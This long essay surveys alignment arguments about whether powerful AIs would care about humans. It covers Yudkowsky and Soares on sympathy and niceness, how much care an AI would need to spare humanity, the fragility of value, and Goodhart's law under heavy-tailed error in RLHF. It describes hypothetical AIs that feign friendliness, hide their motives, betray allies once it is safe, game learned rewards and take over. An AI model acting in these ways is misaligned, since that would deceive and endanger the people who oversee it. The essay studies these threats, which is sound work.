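If human care is only one possible outcome of becoming intelligent, we need to know what produced it. *Sympathetic Minds* (Yudkowsky, 2009) starts with how people predict one another. Another person's brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but each of us has a similar brain and can put it into roughly the same state. Yudkowsky calls this way of predicting people empathy, whereas Batson uses the word for a feeling of concern. Yudkowsky links it to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

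Sympathy, in his sense, goes further. We smile when a friend smiles and wince when she is hurt. The machinery for empathy had already evolved, so sympathy required only a small further change. He suggests that it may have begun with mothers and siblings, since what our relatives wanted generally helped them to survive and reproduce. It could then spread to allies, because the most formidable human is often the one with the most friends. Vampire bats give blood to bats that have fed them, but a general urge to share a friend's feelings prompts many more kinds of help.

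An AI could predict people without taking that step by running a separate model of a human mind and keeping the results apart from its own motives. Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." A paperclipper too weak to seize what it wants would work out which actions made people like it, and might learn to smile. To imagine how it sees us, he suggests picturing yourself as a machine with some levers that produce coins and others that fire a bullet. Agents like this might keep treaties from "calculated fear of reprisal", which is purely instrumental regard.

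Two readers disagreed about how bad merely instrumental regard would be. One thought that a paperclipper unable to overpower people would be as useful a trading partner as a human, though rather creepy. The other replied that it would turn on us as soon as we made a mistake. Both can be right, since the paperclipper could be a useful trading partner until then.

Other writers expect social life to produce care much more widely, a view that *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) describes before arguing against it. On this view, a young mind that grows up among others does better by cooperating with them than by crossing them. Adopting kindness as a final goal may be one of the common ways to succeed, and developers who aim for kindness may not have to aim very precisely. Supporters can also argue that sociopaths haven't taken over the human species because people are fairly good at spotting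 those who only pretend to care, and avoid making deals with them.

As an invented example, suppose a sincere person gains 10 from each partnership and a false friend gains 12 because he sometimes cheats. If people see through one false friend in four and turn him away, he averages 0.75 × 12 = 9 per attempt, less than the sincere person. If they see through only one in ten, he averages 10.8, which is more. Care has the advantage when people catch more than one false friend in six.

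Repeated dealings alone would not be enough to favour care, because they reward *behaving* well, which a sufficiently careful calculator can do without caring. Care has an advantage when others can partly read an agent's motives, or when working out the best moment to betray someone is too difficult or risky. Both were probably true of our ancestors, but a very capable AI might find the calculation easy and hide its motives well.

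Studies of very young children give some support to the idea that caring comes naturally to humans. Doris and colleagues describe experiments in which toddlers of about eighteen months crossed a room, unprompted, to pick up a clothespin an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. Chimpanzees sometimes help in similar ways. The children may have learned that helping wins approval, but they seem too young to be managing their reputations much. Even if they do care, they share a body plan and an evolutionary history with other humans, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about agents that don't.

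A reader of *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* offers another explanation, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread locally, so cooperative creatures often meet others like themselves, and the benefits of cooperation go to cooperators. Restraint can spread among closely related foxes for much the same reason. The reader doubts that this mechanism would help with a powerful AI, which has not evolved alongside us and has little reason to expect our choices to mirror its own.

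### Whether an AI would learn the same lesson

Soares gives four reasons why similar pressures might not produce kindness in a machine.

Kindness is only one way to win trust. An agent could also build a record of honesty, let others inspect its mind, or merge with its allies. In the false friends example, an agent that cared about no one could earn as much as the sincere person if its partners could inspect its mind and check that it would keep its side of the deal.

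He also thinks human kindness is full of details that could have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating provoke anger, and where tolerance ends and friendship begins. A mind in which these details differed might not be kind in any sense we would recognise. Power corrupts humans, and an AI might be vulnerable to some other kind of corruption that nobody knows to guard against.

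Soares's third reason is close to Yudkowsky's. Humans may feel one another's pain because they model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may spread the functions of pain over many parts, so imagining a person's suffering might not affect its motives. He compares people who expect every mind to work like ours to someone who has known only horses and expects all vehicles to taste good when cooked.

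Finally, reflection might destroy whatever kindness an AI had. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might drop the kindness altogether. As with the machine in the valley, small details of how it resolves the conflict could determine which happens.

This last reason could also support the opposite conclusion, since a small amount of kindness can grow under reflection as well as vanish. In Soares's own example, someone who enjoys sneering at a rival group has a slight doubt about it and eventually stops. His other reasons show that kindness depends on particular conditions, but not that those conditions are rare or that developers can't create them. One reader suggested calling kindness "contingent" rather than "unnatural", since it occurs often enough in nature.

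Soares does succeed against the view that social training will be enough for any kind of mind. A weaker hope remains, that some care will get through. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"*, a discussion on LessWrong, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that AIs will quite plausibly be somewhat nice to us, as humans are to animals, though how much that would help us is a separate question.

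### Cooperation without trust

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that people could manage without AIs caring about them, if AIs continued to find cooperation worthwhile. Tolerant societies attract talent and waste less on conflict. He notes that many European scientists, some of them German, ended up working on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. These benefits are greatest when the parties have roughly comparable power, and he thinks there may be important stages in AI development when people and AIs are still closely enough matched for cooperation to be worthwhile.

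In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes explained why cooperation built on trust and reputation might not last among advanced AIs. A human who wants allies has to be charming or share the gains. An AI can do those things too, but it can also copy itself, and it might seize other AIs' computers to run the copies. Very few humans can act like loyal friends for years and then betray their allies as soon as they would benefit. Most have social instincts that hold them back, and the few who lack those instincts tend to be impulsive. An AI could be both ruthless and patient, so a long record of good behaviour would be much less reassuring.

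Byrnes allows that a capable planner could also have a lasting wish to respect norms. But he worries that an agent without that wish can maintain a good reputation just as well, and can also break norms whenever it is safe. Other things being equal, the distant future will then look more like what the ruthless agent wanted.

AIs might read one another's code instead of relying on trust. Byrnes wondered how one AI could prove that the file it handed over was the program it was running. Another reader proposed that the two AIs openly build a third, designed only to carry out their agreement, and transfer their resources to it a little at a time. That might prevent conflict between agents that don't care about each other. Humans would benefit only if they were strong enough to be a party to the agreement, or if one of the AIs making it already cared about them.

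## How much care would be enough

A powerful AI that cared about people only slightly might still let them live if doing so took up almost none of the resources it could reach. Earth is a tiny part of those resources. The dispute is about how little care would be enough, and whether an AI would have even that much.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and asks why it wouldn't leave them alone and mine asteroids. He answers that it can take both the asteroids and Earth, as long as Earth yields more energy than the harvesting uses. The AI could also kill everyone without touching Earth, because if it builds a shell round the Sun to collect its light, the planet will freeze. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once there were cars, and which are still around because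 some people like them.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out how much light people would be asking for. Earth's radius r is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. It catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², out of a sphere of area 4πd²:

share of sunlight = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

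An AI that left a hole in its shell for Earth would therefore lose less than half a billionth of its income. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky credits to the businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. Giving money away at random wouldn't help much either, because he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

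People couldn't count on being able to buy the sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, but his law assumes that both countries go on existing. If people used their sunlight to make goods worth $10 to the AI, and the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth $1,000, it would do better to take the sunlight than to trade for the goods.

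### The threshold

Let w be the weight an agent puts on sparing humanity, and 1 − w the weight it puts on the share of all available resources that it converts to its own purposes. If it takes everything, it scores 1 − w. If sparing people costs it a share c, it scores w + (1 − w)(1 − c) by sparing them. The second score is higher when

w / (1 − w) > c

The w in the earlier formula U = P + wH corresponds to w/(1 − w) here. If sunlight is all the agent gives up by leaving the hole, it will leave it only if w is above about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that gave people one part in a billion of its concern would therefore leave the hole, but an agent that gave them none would close it, however small it was.

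In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would have to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. His essay about sunlight is aimed at people who think the size of the solar system will protect them from an AI that doesn't care about them at all, and it succeeds against them.

Christiano's reply to Soares is about agents with a w slightly above zero. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a very weak preference about people, for or against, would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Soares answered, with some exasperation, that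 his essay was only about AIs that don't care. Soares also argues separately that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives reflection and great power, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

### What raises the threshold

An AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* says the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. By sparing the Sun, an agent that could never leave the solar system would give up nearly all the matter it could reach, while one that could reach all hundred billion stars in our galaxy would give up about 10⁻¹¹ of the total. An AI could also dismantle the Sun and keep people alive by other means. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, though growing their food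 would take more.

An agent that plans to spread through space would probably lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. The universe is expanding, so the later the agent sets out, the fewer galaxies it can reach. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would slow it by about a month. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt compares several ways of keeping people alive. He thinks an AI would probably need less than a month to put everyone in shelters before wrecking the planet. Leaving the planet intact would mean building more of its industry in space, which he thinks would delay it by less than three years. The least demanding way might be to scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, called uploads, although many people would regard that as death.

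These losses are small only for a patient agent. If an agent values everything 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or about 0.9 per cent, of everything it hopes for from a month's delay. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have more reason to accept a deal and less reason to seize power, since much of the value would be gone by the time they succeeded.

Another reason Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people is that they could build a second superintelligence, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to watch them for ever. If sparing them carries a one in a million risk that a rival takes half of everything, the expected loss is 0.000001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of everything, about a thousand times the loss from leaving them the sunlight. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk to well under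 one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every person need not use much more energy than the people do. Soares may well be right that killing people is easier than guarding them, but an agent that cared a little about them might still guard them.

Christiano is most worried about war between AIs. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to what AIs can gain in total, but it could decide which of them gets it. If stopping to protect people would lose an AI a tenth of what it could win, it would stop only if w were above about 0.09, so slight care would not be enough. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner could be kind while giving up very little.

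| What sparing people involves | Share lost (c) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people only as uploads | about 10⁻¹² | Greenblatt's guess |
| Leaving Earth its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yudkowsky's calculation |
| Leaving the planet intact | about 10⁻⁹ | Greenblatt's guess |
| A small risk from a rival AI | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Invented example |
| A month's delay for an impatient agent | 0.009 | Invented example |
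| Falling behind in a war | 0.1 | Invented example |

### Slight care and diminishing returns

The formula measures care against a share of resources, so an agent with w = 10⁻⁸ will give up a billionth of what it could have, whether that is one star or 10²⁰ stars. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that slight care need not work like this. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples.

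Suppose an agent values every star equally and would give up as many as a thousand stars to save Earth. If it can reach 10²⁰ stars and saving Earth means giving up a billionth of them, it would lose 10¹¹ stars, about as many as there are in our galaxy. That is far more than a thousand, so it will keep the stars and let Earth be destroyed.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large the total. He finds this a natural way to care, and he doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that people are bad at feeling the difference between huge numbers, and that a superintelligence need not share this weakness. Greenblatt has a point about people, who often object to killing in itself. But as he concedes, an agent that cares only about how matter ends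 up would not share that objection.

Diminishing returns could save Earth even if the agent places a fixed value on it. Suppose each doubling of the agent's resources is worth the same to it, so that going from one star to two is worth as much as going from 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹. Losing a billionth of its resources is then as bad for it as losing about 1.4 billionths of a doubling, however many stars it has. If it values Earth at a millionth of a doubling, it will give up the galaxy to spare Earth. If its returns diminished faster than this, it would need to care even less. It would still need to care a little, because otherwise it would take the galaxy for even a tiny gain.

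Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be so easily satisfied. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. An AI that prefers to do little work might also build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could take the least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, at least one can probably always be served by a little more energy. These are good reasons not to count on every AI being content with a few gigawatts. They are less decisive for an AI with mixed motives, because its insatiable desire would have to outweigh any desire to leave Earth alone.

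### Whether the weight is above zero

Christiano thinks there are many ways a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, because preferences form messily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has a thousand motives and each has a one in a thousand chance of including some concern for people. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But this assumes the motives are independent. If the same training shaped all of them, they might all lack concern for people for the same reason.

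Christiano's main example is humans, who he estimates would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the interests of weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. One species is a small sample, but it makes it hard to be very confident that an AI will have less than a millionth as much kindness as humans do. AIs trained on human writing also learn from a species in which mild kindness is common, and developers reward them for treating people well. Soares replies that an AI's ability to predict how a caring person sounds is little evidence that it cares.

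The human example can also support pessimism. People spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them. Similarly, an AI might give a millionth of its concern to leaving people alone and a thousandth to turning this particular planet into a data centre. Christiano himself thinks preferences like the second are more likely than pure indifference to kill everyone.

Very weak motives are also easy to neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well, even those that need few resources, because attending to them takes effort. He considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would slightly want people to live but never act on it.

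Reflection could also remove the motive, for instance if the AI decided it was arbitrary to favour the people now alive over others who could exist instead. Christiano doubts that humans would abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they thought about it longer. But an AI's concern could be much weaker to begin with, or take a different form.

Greenblatt gives a 35 per cent chance that AIs will care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. One of his readers puts the chance that training produces suitable care at about 1 per cent. No experiment has measured anything like this, so the gap between the estimates mostly reflects different views of how minds form. Greenblatt's hopes for human survival also depend on the possibility that aliens or other powerful beings might reward an AI for keeping people alive.

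### Surviving, and in what condition

The formula leaves out what the agent takes "sparing humanity" to mean. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved facsimile and let the originals die. He compares this to people setting out to preserve nature and then redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical AI whose drive, a bit like conservationism, might lead it to preserve only some version of humanity.

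This sort of care could be worse than none. An indifferent AI would kill people, but one that cared about a distorted idea of humanity might keep them alive in a condition they would hate. Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as a kind of death. A larger w would not help, since the AI would only try harder to bring about the wrong thing.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes finding out what others want. If people saw that a weaker species loathed their help, most would try something else. Soares isn't convinced that an AI would care in this way, but the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a badly made AI would keep existing people and warp them, rather than kill them.

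Even an AI that cared about people in the right way, but gave that care a weight of only a billionth, might leave them on one planet or in shelters, with no say in what happens anywhere else. Soares thinks the difference between that and extinction is small compared with the loss of everything humanity could have done with the stars. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether an AI will kill them and their families, so anyone who tells them it almost certainly will should have good grounds.

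Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AIs which had seized power would have a slight motive to keep people alive, strong enough to protect them from industrial expansion. He still expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and gives a one in four chance that everyone does. This is partly because an AI that is still fighting for control may find it useful to kill people it would later have spared.

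## Fragility of value: when a near miss counts as a paperclipper

An AI that spared humanity could still decide what to do with every other star. The fifth premise of the case for expecting paperclippers is that it would turn those stars into something nearly worthless. This is easy to believe of an agent that wants paperclips, but Yudkowsky also believes it of many agents whose values are almost human. He thinks value is fragile, meaning that if an agent pursues slightly wrong values hard enough, it produces a future with almost nothing good in it, much as a paperclipper would.

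### One missing ingredient

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. A mind that wants pleasant feelings, but doesn't care whether they match anything real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so. A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible. He thinks losing any one of these values would ruin the future, though he allows that some other losses would not.

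He doesn't object to a strange future. If all goes well, he expects a galaxy full of unfamiliar beings who enjoy things we can't imagine. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that we might even want to be friends with aliens who shared only our sympathy, boredom and consciousness. But he thinks a wonderful future will exist only if somebody who wants it brings it about, and a paperclipper wouldn't want it.

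A mind has to try new things to find better ones, but Yudkowsky argues that this takes only a limited amount of exploring, so a clever mind need not get bored. Suppose a traveller will spend 1,000 nights in a town with 20 restaurants and cares only about how good the food is. She can try each restaurant once and eat at the best one for the other 980 nights. Most people would want a change long before the end, because they like novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to give us that liking, and that most possible optimisers would lack it.

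### Faces without noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of small difference. Each of his minds has one human value set to zero, so we can't infer much from them about a mind that has all the values but gets each one slightly wrong. We could equally call human faces fragile, she writes, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A program that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory may. Forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people would make if they tried to write down human values from memory, which she guesses was closer to the plan in 2009.

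How much a mistake matters depends partly on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is their average, losing one part still leaves 0.9. If it is their product, losing one leaves nothing, but getting every part 95 per cent right leaves 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. With a hundred parts, the same small errors leave 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is less than 0.01. So Grace's distinction matters a great deal if value is a product of a few factors, but much less if it is a product of very many.

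*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also considers value as a product of factors. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the future could fall far short of what humanity could achieve, even with abundance and no obvious catastrophe. On this view, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia (roughly, a future close to the best possible) and a 40 per cent chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed future that merely seems wonderful. But the essay grants that such a future would be wonderful in absolute terms, so a future can be much worse than the best one without being anything like a universe of paperclips.

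### When a high score stops meaning much

Grace's comparison with faces leaves out optimisation. A program that draws faces usually produces typical ones, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. The picture that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. Yudkowsky's claim about fragility draws on a version called extremal Goodhart. As Carlsmith explains it, a slightly wrong measure may track true value well among the options people normally consider, but may stop tracking it across the far larger range that an extreme optimiser searches. If the measure stops tracking value completely, the option with the highest score is likely to be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith adds that this is far from a proof, because it still needs an explanation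 of when and why the tracking fails.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study a simpler problem in which the answer is exact. Suppose an optimiser chooses among plans by a score

X = V + E

where V is a plan's true value and E is an error independent of V. If V and E both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and their variances are σ²V and σ²E, then

expected V given X = x is x · σ²V / (σ²V + σ²E)

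For example, if V has a variance of 1 and E has a variance of 4, the fraction is 1/5. A plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 4. So a harder search still finds better plans on average, even though most of the score is error.

Very large values are extremely rare under a bell curve. Of cases at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above. A huge total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly large V and a fairly large E together.

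Errors behave differently when they have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more likely than they would be with light tails. Wealth has heavy tails, so a few people own more than a million times the average, whereas nobody is three times as tall as average because height has light tails.

For example, suppose a plan's true value is at least n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and its error is at least n with probability 1/n². The table compares two ways of reaching a given score.

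| Score | Chance that true value alone reaches it | Chance that error alone reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 400 |

At a score of 4, the two explanations are equally likely. At 20, error is about 2,600 times as likely as the other explanation, so a plan with that score is almost certainly an ordinary plan that the measure badly overrates.

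Thomas and Kwa prove that if the tails of the error E are heavy enough, and those of true value V are sufficiently lighter, the expected V falls back to its ordinary average as the score rises without limit. In their example, a little optimisation improves V and a lot undoes the improvement. If E's tails are lighter than exponential, the expected V keeps growing, provided V has no upper limit. If V's tails are much heavier than E's, nearly all the optimisation goes into V. In this model, the fragility of value depends on the tails. Thomas and Kwa don't know how heavy V's tails are in real life, so they recommend making sure that E's are light.

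Thomas and Kwa call the fall back to average "catastrophic", but one reader objected that an optimiser which does no better than average has done no harm. In a technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, they prove that choosing plans by their score never does worse than choosing at random, as long as the error is independent. How bad the fall to average is depends on what choosing at random would do. A weak agent that acts at random leaves the world much as it was, but they suggest that a superintelligence acting at random might put the whole world into a random state, and the result would again be the box of sand.

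### Errors that depend on where you look

The assumption that V and E are independent is the weakest part of this model, and it means that the proof does not cover extremal Goodhart. One critic of the essay gives the example of smiles. A smile is normally a good sign that someone is happy, so the error is small. But if an optimiser fills the world with smiling dummies, smiles no longer have any connection to happiness and the error becomes enormous.

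An example in the same discussion shows how much independence matters. If V follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and every plan has an independent error with variance 4, the expected V rises without limit as the score rises, as in the calculation above. Removing the error from every plan whose true value is above 1 or below −1 makes the measure more accurate, but the best plans can then no longer score above their true value. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to plans with true values between −1 and 1 and large errors, and the expected V levels off at about 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but plans with true values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score.) So light tails don't guarantee safety when the error depends on the plan.

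*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the mathematics to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a model on a reward learned from people's judgements and usually penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. If the reward's errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty allows the best policies to reach any level of true value. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

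A later comment on the 2023 essay reports that Cassidy Laidlaw has proved that a stricter penalty can limit the gap between reward and true value. But the system can then do very little that the original model would have been extremely unlikely to do, so the penalty protects people from extreme errors by giving up extreme optimisation.

Letting people correct an optimiser can also help. Another comment describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people care about several things, and getting more of one leaves less for the others. An optimiser that knows about only some of these things sacrifices all the rest, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. But if people can keep changing what it optimises for, the result is fairly good.

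### Humans as paperclippers

The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't specific to machines. Carlsmith asks why, if small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, the differences between people aren't fatal as well.

Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in an experience machine, which gives its user a perfect life that isn't real. If they still thought so after long reflection, Yudkowsky's argument would make them paperclippers from his point of view. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth a lot more than one full of paperclips.

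Classical and negative utilitarians are another example. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians only want to minimise suffering. They may give to the same hospital, but if each could remake the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might leave it empty.

One side can lose much more than the other when its rival wins. Suppose a future contains a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering. The classical utilitarian scores it at 999,999 and would lose all of that if the negative utilitarian won and left the universe empty. The negative utilitarian scores it at −1, so she would lose only one unit if the classical utilitarian won. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best. Carlsmith imagines that one wants "hedonium-1" and the other wants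 "hedonium-2", and each might then see the other's paradise as paperclips.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one train goes to Richmond and another goes in the opposite direction to Warm Springs. Nearly all moral systems condemn stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same everyday cases. But if the systems are taken to extremes, one might recommend a universe of rats on heroin and another an eternity of hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

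People also differ in more ordinary ways. Two complete egoists, for example, have different goals because each wants good things for themselves. If reflection can send an AI's tangled motives in unpredictable directions, as Soares expects, it could do the same to ours.

The argument also applies to one person over time. A woman who reads a book or falls in love may have slightly different values afterwards. If slight differences in values are disastrous, she should try to become dictator of the universe before she changes. Carlsmith calls trusting only one's present self an even deeper atheism. He doesn't recommend it and says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it either. But he thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it, unless we weaken one of them or find a reason why people are safer for one another than AIs are.

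The conclusion is absurd enough to cast doubt on the view that values must be exactly right, but it doesn't show which assumption to give up. Small differences in values may be less damaging than claimed, or it may be wrong to assume that any one agent will control everything.

### Hanson on our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people hold AIs to a standard that future humans would also fail. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that even without AI, our future "was never going to be aligned". Human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, someone who lived another 40 years would see 2,000 years' worth of cultural change. Romans of 2,000 years ago enjoyed watching men fight to the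 death, and our descendants' values may seem as alien to us as the Romans' do. Those descendants may also become more powerful than we are within our lifetimes.

Hanson admits that a takeover by one AI would differ from this, because it would happen faster and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. But he doubts that it matters much whether our successors come from "metal and math" or from parents. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or marking it out as a group to distrust and dominate. He attributes this partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith agrees that there is some tension here with liberal ideals, but asks whether fearing an uncontrolled other is always the bad kind of othering.

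Hanson also denies that peace depends mainly on shared values. In the Quillette article, he points out that working adults could try to kill all retired people and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and social disapproval. They also have reason to fear that if they succeeded, somebody might later do the same to them.

Hanson is right that different values alone can't explain why we should fear AIs more than our great-grandchildren. But his comparison doesn't show that the differences are similar in size. Even the Romans loved their children and disliked pain, and future humans will probably inherit the same feelings unless somebody removes them. One reader complained that the blog post hardly mentions an important difference, that everybody dies in the AI scenario. Hanson replies by asking how sure we are that human descendants who had changed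 that much would spare earlier generations. Fear of punishment restrains an AI only while somebody is strong enough to punish it.

### How people live with different values

Carlsmith questions the hope that human values would converge if everyone reflected for long enough, so that his friends and Yudkowsky would come to agree about experience machines. People share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but he notes that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough. He also considers convergence a suspiciously convenient assumption for a deep atheist.

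Convergence needn't be perfect, though. Grace suggests that human values after reflection fill a region rather than a single point, and that even one person might end up in different parts of it, depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside the region would be no worse for us, on average, than another human in the same position. We then need to compare how far training misses human values with how far people differ from one another. Grace thinks the miss could be very small, since people also learn many of their values from examples, and developers can give an AI more examples. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share our values, because it could want almost anything.

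Caring about one another also helps people live with their differences, but even people who don't care can live side by side if limited resources satisfy them. Suppose a thousand egoists each want a large garden and nothing else. None of them would value a world with only somebody else's garden, but if there is land for a million gardens, they can all have what they want. This fails if even one of them wants endless gardens and is strong enough to take them. It is also unclear why only humans should be so easily satisfied. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give AIs limited wants too, if limited wants would solve the problem between people.

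He himself emphasises the balance of power. Humans have never all shared one utility function, and we don't know what most of our neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. Laws, constitutions and rival interests limit what any one person can do, so we don't have to find out. The problem with the imaginary dictator may therefore be its unchecked power more than the slight difference between its values and ours.

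Divided power is not enough by itself, however, because AIs that each want something different, such as staples, drawing pins or paperclips, could share the universe peacefully and leave nothing for us. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but don't need to rule everything.

A commenter on his essay uses population growth to argue against the strict view. If I am worse off whenever the world gains powerful beings who don't fully share my values, and other people don't fully share them, then every birth makes me worse off. Yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Each person's share of power is a tenth as large in the bigger world, but each may still be richer if more people means more trade and invention. The commenter likewise doubts that a world of 80 billion human-level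 agents, 90 per cent of them AIs, would have to be worse for him than one of 8 billion humans.

This is a good objection to treating every difference in values as a threat. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's worry, because an ordinary baby does not grow up to control the universe. The commenter himself makes an exception for AIs that are warlike, stay outside human culture or naturally band together against people.

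## Which agents fall outside the category

A baby may grow up to disagree with its neighbours about almost everything, but nobody would call it a paperclipper. It is too weak to take over the universe. It will probably come to care about other people, and to leave their property alone even when it doesn't care about them. And if its descendants did end up running everything, the result would probably contain friendship, jokes and other things its neighbours value. An agent can have any of these features without the others, so someone who says that it is "not a paperclipper" could mean four different things:

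- Scale: it doesn't optimise the world on a large scale, because it is too weak or wants too little.
- Care: it gives the welfare or wishes of others weight for their own sake.
- Respect: it leaves alone what belongs to others, even if it doesn't share their aims.
- Worth: the future it would build is worth something to those others.

By definition, an agent that clearly passes any one of the tests of scale, care or worth is not a paperclipper. Respect isn't part of the definition, but an agent that really respects others is much less dangerous to live beside. Care and respect count only if they would last once the agent was strong enough to ignore everyone else.

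In the table, "yes" means that the agent passes the test.

| Agent | Scale | Care | Respect | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal paperclip maximiser | No | No | No | No |
| Classical utilitarian with unlimited power | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Law-abiding humans who like paperclips | Until they dominate | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Child-eating aliens | Unclear | Not enough for their children | Not for their children | Mixed at best |
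| Powerful sadist | No | No, ill will | No | Worse than nothing |
| Egoist | Usually | No | While it pays | A little |
| Bear | Yes | Not for people | No | Builds nothing |
| Evolution | No | No | No | Mixed |
| Corporation | Partly | Through its staff | Mostly while the law is enforced | Mixed |
| Agent that stops at "good enough" | Usually | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Depends on its goal |
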